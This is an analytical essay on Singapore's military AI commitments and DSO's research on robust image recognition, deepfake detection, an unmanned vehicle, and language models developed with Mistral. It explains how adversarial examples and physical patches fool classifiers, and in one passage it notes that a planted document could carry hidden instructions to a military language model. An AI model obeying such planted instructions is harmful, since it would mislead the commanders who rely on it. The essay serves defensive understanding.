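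The Pathways document addresses part of this criticism by giving governments much more guidance on what to do. It still has no budget, and many of its verbs are weak, such as "encourage" and "consider". Harjani and Liu found that it left out three of the Global Commission's five core recommendations: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a network of experts to spread knowledge. The last two would have provided some of the mechanisms that Harjani had asked for a year earlier.

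Harjani and Liu of RSIS also complain that support is falling. Even the Spanish list has only 45 countries, well short of the 60 or more that endorsed the Blueprint, and the Pathways document is the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China has endorsed. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments wary of signing joint statements. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Both explanations are plausible. If Afina is right, REAIM lost some signatures because the document was more concrete, and therefore more useful. Harjani and Liu reject a third explanation, that the UN track has drawn states away from REAIM, because the same two countries lead both.

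At the summit, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. Ng had made a similar point in Seoul in 2024, when he said that all countries would want to get the most out of AI "to gain an edge over their adversaries". This includes Singapore, which itself relies on a technical edge.

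Even so, Harjani and Liu think REAIM is still relevant. They point out that the middle powers that created it can also sustain it. Horowitz and Kahn agree, and propose that REAIM take over the training and other practical help that the Political Declaration's members used to organise. They would keep inviting the United States and China but would not worry about how much both countries take part.

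Singapore's leaders have argued along similar lines about AI in general. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that it was too late to ask for a pause in AI development, but that new institutions could set safeguards and standards. He proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026) and called for common rules and testing standards (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). A month later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong took a more modest line, saying that interested countries and other parties could together start a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. He recommended a "practical and flexible approach" (CNA, *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, 2026).

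Wong's approach suits some military problems better than others. A limit on autonomous weapons would do little for Singapore's security if the strongest armed forces ignored it. But a method for testing image-recognition software or a report on why a drone failed is just as useful to Singapore and South Korea even if China does not take part. It is less clear how much the willing states would tell each other. Under the Pathways document, they share information on their policies and oversight only "where consistent with national security", and defence laboratories have particular reason to keep test results and failure reports secret.

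## What DSO's AI work contributes to the commitments

At its anniversary showcase in July 2022, DSO demonstrated image-recognition software that worked even on tampered images. The demonstration is the clearest public link between DSO's research and Singapore's "robust" principle, which requires developers to design systems that withstand malicious actors. Tham reported that AI scientist Terence Neo showed how added "noise" could mislead image-recognition AI, while DSO's model still recognised the actress Elizabeth Olsen. Neo gave the military example of an enemy placing a specific pattern on a tank, which might cause the AI to miss the tank, mistake it for another target or classify it as something harmless.

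### Adversarial examples and denoising

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that an AI model misreads it. To a model, a picture is a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. Call the picture x, its correct label y and the model f. The "loss" L(f(x), y) measures how wrong the model's answer is. During training, engineers adjust the model to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the picture to make the loss large:

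maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the list of changes to the pixels, and ε is the limit on their size. If no pixel can change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, a person will hardly notice the difference. Random noise of that size rarely fools a good model because its effects mostly cancel out. The attacker instead chooses the changes together, so that thousands of small changes push the model towards the same mistake.

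Neo said that DSO made its models robust through techniques such as image denoising. A denoiser is a separate program, usually a neural network, that learns to restore clean pictures from noisy ones. It processes the suspect picture before the classifier does, so the classifier's input is the cleaned version, D(x + δ). If the denoiser has removed most of δ, this input is close to the original. But the denoiser can't perfectly distinguish the details the attacker added from real ones, so it also removes some real ones. *Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) examined this trade-off between accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack, and also proposed adding randomness to make the defence harder for attackers to plan around.

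The main danger is that an attacker who knows about the denoiser can search for a δ that survives it. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising* (2022) describes tests of denoisers against deliberately chosen noise, with typical changes of about 5 or 7 brightness levels per pixel. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), a thesis that includes the same work, reports that existing denoisers were vulnerable. Training them on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary noise helped. These experiments measured the quality of the restored picture, not whether a classifier could then label it, but they show why a denoising defence needs testing against attackers who know about it.

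Researchers have kept working on the approach. In *DISCO*, Ho and Vasconcelos proposed a network that predicts a clean colour for each pixel from its surroundings. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reported that a "purification" method its researchers presented in 2025 had set a new benchmark against both attackers who knew the model's inner workings and those who did not. Tham's article gives no such detail about DSO's model, so readers cannot tell how strong an attack it withstood.

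The formula also fits the Olsen picture better than it fits the tank. Someone hiding a tank can't edit every pixel of the enemy's photograph, but they can attach a patch. A patch can change a small part of the picture as much as they like, though it has to work in different light and from different angles. Lohn and Aguirre (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, placed printed patches in desert scenes and tested them on models trained on aerial and satellite images. The attacks were "entirely ineffective". DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, said in *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations of such attacks had taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and have access to the model.

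Neo's tank may therefore be harder to hide than the demonstration suggested, although one patch's failure in a desert in 2022 is weak evidence of how a better patch would perform in a city today. The defence is also uncertain, because software that recognises an actress through digital noise might still miss a tank with a patch on its roof.

DSO works on patches. RICE Media's *Deepfakes Are Getting More Real. Here’s How To Weed Them Out*, an undated article that DSO sponsored, includes a photograph of DSO scientist Jansen Jarret Sta Maria holding one. He says that all AI is technically vulnerable and that DSO must keep updating its models because attackers keep finding new methods. This supports the Political Declaration's call for testing throughout a system's life. But neither the article nor Tham's report gives accuracy figures. DSO's scientists publish papers, some of which may include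 such results, but no known paper describes the model from the showcase.

### A worked example

Suppose that engineers test a model on 1,000 images, first clean and then under attack, and repeat both tests with a denoiser. These invented figures show the number of images it labels correctly:

| | Clean images | Images under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without denoising | 950 | 300 |
| With denoising | 920 | 700 |

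Denoising loses 30 correct answers on clean images and gains 400 on attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally serious, it reduces total errors only when attackers have altered more than about 7 per cent of the images (30 divided by 430). A camera watching a harbour in peacetime might never receive an altered image, in which case the denoiser would make it slightly less accurate. The denoiser could be essential in a war against an enemy who knew about the camera.

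Engineers might avoid the loss by using the denoiser only when they detect an attack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes one detection method, in which developers deliberately plant weaknesses, or "trapdoors", in a model. An attacker's search tends to find these weaknesses first, and the resulting image produces a recognisable pattern of activity inside the network.

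Singapore's "reliable" principle applies mainly to the clean figures, and its "robust" principle mainly to the figures under attack. In this example, the same change makes the model more robust but less reliable in ordinary use. Neither principle sets a threshold, so MINDEF could accept or reject both 920 and 700 without contradicting either principle.

The totals also don't show which mistakes the model makes. With denoising, it still misclassifies 300 of the attacked images. These may mostly be tanks labelled as trucks, which could lose the SAF a battle, or buses labelled as tanks, which could lead to civilian deaths. A useful test report would count these two kinds of error separately and record how much the attackers knew about the system.

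### The Robust AI Grand Challenge

In December 2022, AI Singapore launched the *Robust AI Grand Challenge*, a research competition organised with DSO and MINDEF's Future Systems and Technology Directorate. Researchers had to design vision systems for autonomous vehicles that "recover at least 80% of their original accuracy" after physical attacks. In the worked example, the target would be 760 images (80 per cent of 950), and the denoised model would fall 60 short.

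The organisers offered the target as a research goal, and there is no sign that MINDEF uses it to decide which systems to accept. It would be a weak safety standard. A model that met it exactly would still misread 240 of the 1,000 attacked images. Because the target is relative to the model's original accuracy, a poor model that read only 600 clean images correctly would need to read 480 correctly under attack.

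The competition is closer to battlefield conditions than the Olsen picture because the attacker alters physical objects, such as road signs. It covers three tasks: detecting objects, judging distance with two cameras, and labelling each part of a scene. AI Singapore offered three teams up to S$4 million each over three years, along with access to real-world data and physical trials. Successful teams could then receive up to S$5 million over two years to adapt their methods for civilian and military use.

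The grants were announced in July 2023, so the first stage of the robustness work should have ended around mid-2026. Grants from a second competition, on new materials, were announced at the same time, and AI Singapore's *S$20M research funding to address challenges* (2023) gives a combined total of up to S$20 million for five teams. DSO's part in the research itself is less clear. For one of the projects, AI Singapore's *Development of Stable, Robust and Secure Intelligent Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* lists investigators from two universities and the government research agency A*STAR, and a collaborator from TikTok, but nobody from DSO. The evidence shows that DSO helped to define the problem, but any solution should be credited mainly to the teams.

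### Manipulated media and the Harrier vehicle

DSO also builds tools to detect fakes. According to RICE Media, DSO principal researcher Tan Lee Ngee leads work on audio deepfakes, which are recordings that imitate a real person's voice. *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence, Mr Heng Chee How* (2023) describes a DSO tool that ranks documents by relevance and highlights possible fake news. The tool uses natural language inference, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another.

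These tools protect people from other people's AI, whereas the four principles and the international texts concern the armed forces' own systems. The tools fall under the commitments only because they are also military AI systems and can be wrong. If one recording in 1,000 were fake, a detector that caught every fake but also flagged 1 per cent of genuine recordings would raise about ten false alarms for each fake it caught. An analyst with time to check could tolerate that, but a commander deciding whether an order was genuine might not. Neither RICE Media nor Heng gives an error rate for DSO's tools.

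DSO began developing the Harrier, an unmanned ground vehicle, in 2021. Tham reports that it can navigate unknown terrain, including indoors, while making a three-dimensional map. The "safe" principle would require it not to endanger nearby soldiers or equipment. If the vehicle relies on cameras, the "robust" principle would also matter, because a misleading pattern on a wall could send it the wrong way.

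A demonstration can show that a vehicle can cross a room, but to judge its safety, the SAF would need to know how often it hits things, what it does when a sensor fails and how quickly a person can stop it. Tham's article, a magazine report on an exhibition, includes none of this. Heng said a year later that the army would field unmanned ground vehicles for logistics, but did not identify them as Harriers.

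### Language models and Mistral

In March 2025 MINDEF, DSTA and DSO announced a partnership with the French company Mistral AI to develop generative AI for the SAF. DSTA's *Tapping Technology and Partnerships to Navigate an Uncertain Tomorrow* (2025) gives the purpose as improving "sensemaking and decision support", for example in mission planning. According to the fuller announcement in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, the partners would adapt Mistral's existing language models and develop a new mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many smaller networks, or "experts", but uses only a few for each piece of text, so it needs less computation than its size suggests. The SAF would be able to run the models on its own computers without an internet connection.

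DSO's role here is unusually well documented, though mostly by Mistral, which has an interest in praising the result. Chieu Hai Leong, who leads DSO's language-model research, says in Mistral's undated customer story *Building sovereign defense AI* that DSO wants to be able to train its own models "from the ground up". DSO had trained its own models for years but had little experience with large mixture-of-experts models. Mistral's engineers supplied that experience, and the two teams built a multilingual model together.

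This work bears on at least three of the principles. A language model can invent facts, a danger Heng mentioned in 2023 when he spoke of "serious consequences" for critical decisions. If a planner asks which bridges can carry a tank and the model makes up a weight limit, it is not reliable. The "responsible" principle would require a defined use, so that a commander doesn't rely on a document search tool for advice on targets. An enemy could also plant a document containing hidden instructions for the model. Keeping the system offline protects it from outsiders and from a supplier who withdraws service, but not from such a document if intelligence staff load it themselves.

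Mistral reports that the model led its class on Southeast Asian language benchmarks and met "the performance threshold for DSO's operational use cases". The second claim implies that someone had set a threshold. Mistral doesn't say what the threshold was, name the benchmarks or mention tests for invented facts or hostile inputs, so the threshold may have concerned only language ability.

HTX, a civilian agency that develops technology for Singapore's police and other public safety services, has revealed slightly more about its own work with Mistral, which it says includes AI safety benchmarks tailored to Singapore. Even a list of the subjects such benchmarks cover would show outsiders what an agency worries about, without revealing the scores. DSO and its partners may have similar tests for military use.

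DSO and Mistral have since started a second phase, on small reasoning models that can run on autonomous systems in the field, which Chieu calls "an ambitious goal". This work would make the "safe" principle relevant to language models as well, because a model's error might cause a machine to move wrongly instead of only giving a planner a wrong answer. The ability to disengage or deactivate a system, one of the Declaration's safeguards, would also matter more. Mistral describes the aim of this phase but does not describe any tests.

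### Work documented as DSTA's or the armed forces'

DSTA has made the most explicit public commitments to testing and is working on verification and validation frameworks for autonomous systems. DSO could be one of its research partners, and DSO's work on adversarial attacks would be useful for deciding what to test. This is an inference, since GovInsider names DSO only in connection with Mistral.

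DSTA expanded its own collaboration with Mistral on 18 June 2026, as listed in DSTA's *News Releases*. The new work covers drone navigation and AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, the two organisations will also develop methods to "evaluate, monitor and govern" agents. This is closer to testing and assurance than anything in Mistral's account of its work with DSO. Both projects involve autonomous machines, but the announcement doesn't mention DSO, so the planned work cannot be credited to it.

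The same caution applies to other military AI in Singapore. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Gaia, a generative AI assistant that can switch between language models, belongs to DSTA. In February 2026, the American company Shield AI announced that the air force and DSTA had used its software to "independently design, test, and deploy mission autonomy" for drones (ASDNews, 2026). The announcement suggests that DSTA and the air force can do a good deal of testing without DSO, and it weakens the assumption that every difficult AI problem in the defence establishment goes to DSO.

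### Military advantage and responsible use

Robust image recognition would be valuable to the SAF even if Singapore had no principles on military AI, because an armed force that can see through an enemy's deception is more likely to win. The research also has an offensive use, since someone who knows which patterns fool a model can put them on Singapore's own tanks. DARPA's title includes the phrase "warfighting advantage", although its programme addresses the same weaknesses as the "robust" principle.

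If a better model correctly recognises a bus driver as a civilian, the driver benefits whatever DSO's motive was. Research done for advantage can therefore serve a commitment just as well as research done out of duty. But a more accurate model is also a more useful weapon component, and the SAF might respond to better results by giving the software more dangerous work or reducing human supervision. The number of errors could then rise even as the error rate fell.

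Technologists could help to prevent this if someone consulted them early enough. Speaking to an international audience at the defence technology summit in March 2025, Ng complained that the people who create new technology are often left out of discussions about its safeguards or "called in late". He wanted them involved from the start, with the same speaking rights as others, but did not mention DSO. Evidence that DSO's engineers had delayed a system after a failed test, or persuaded the SAF to restrict its use, would link their research to the commitments much more firmly than another successful demonstration would.
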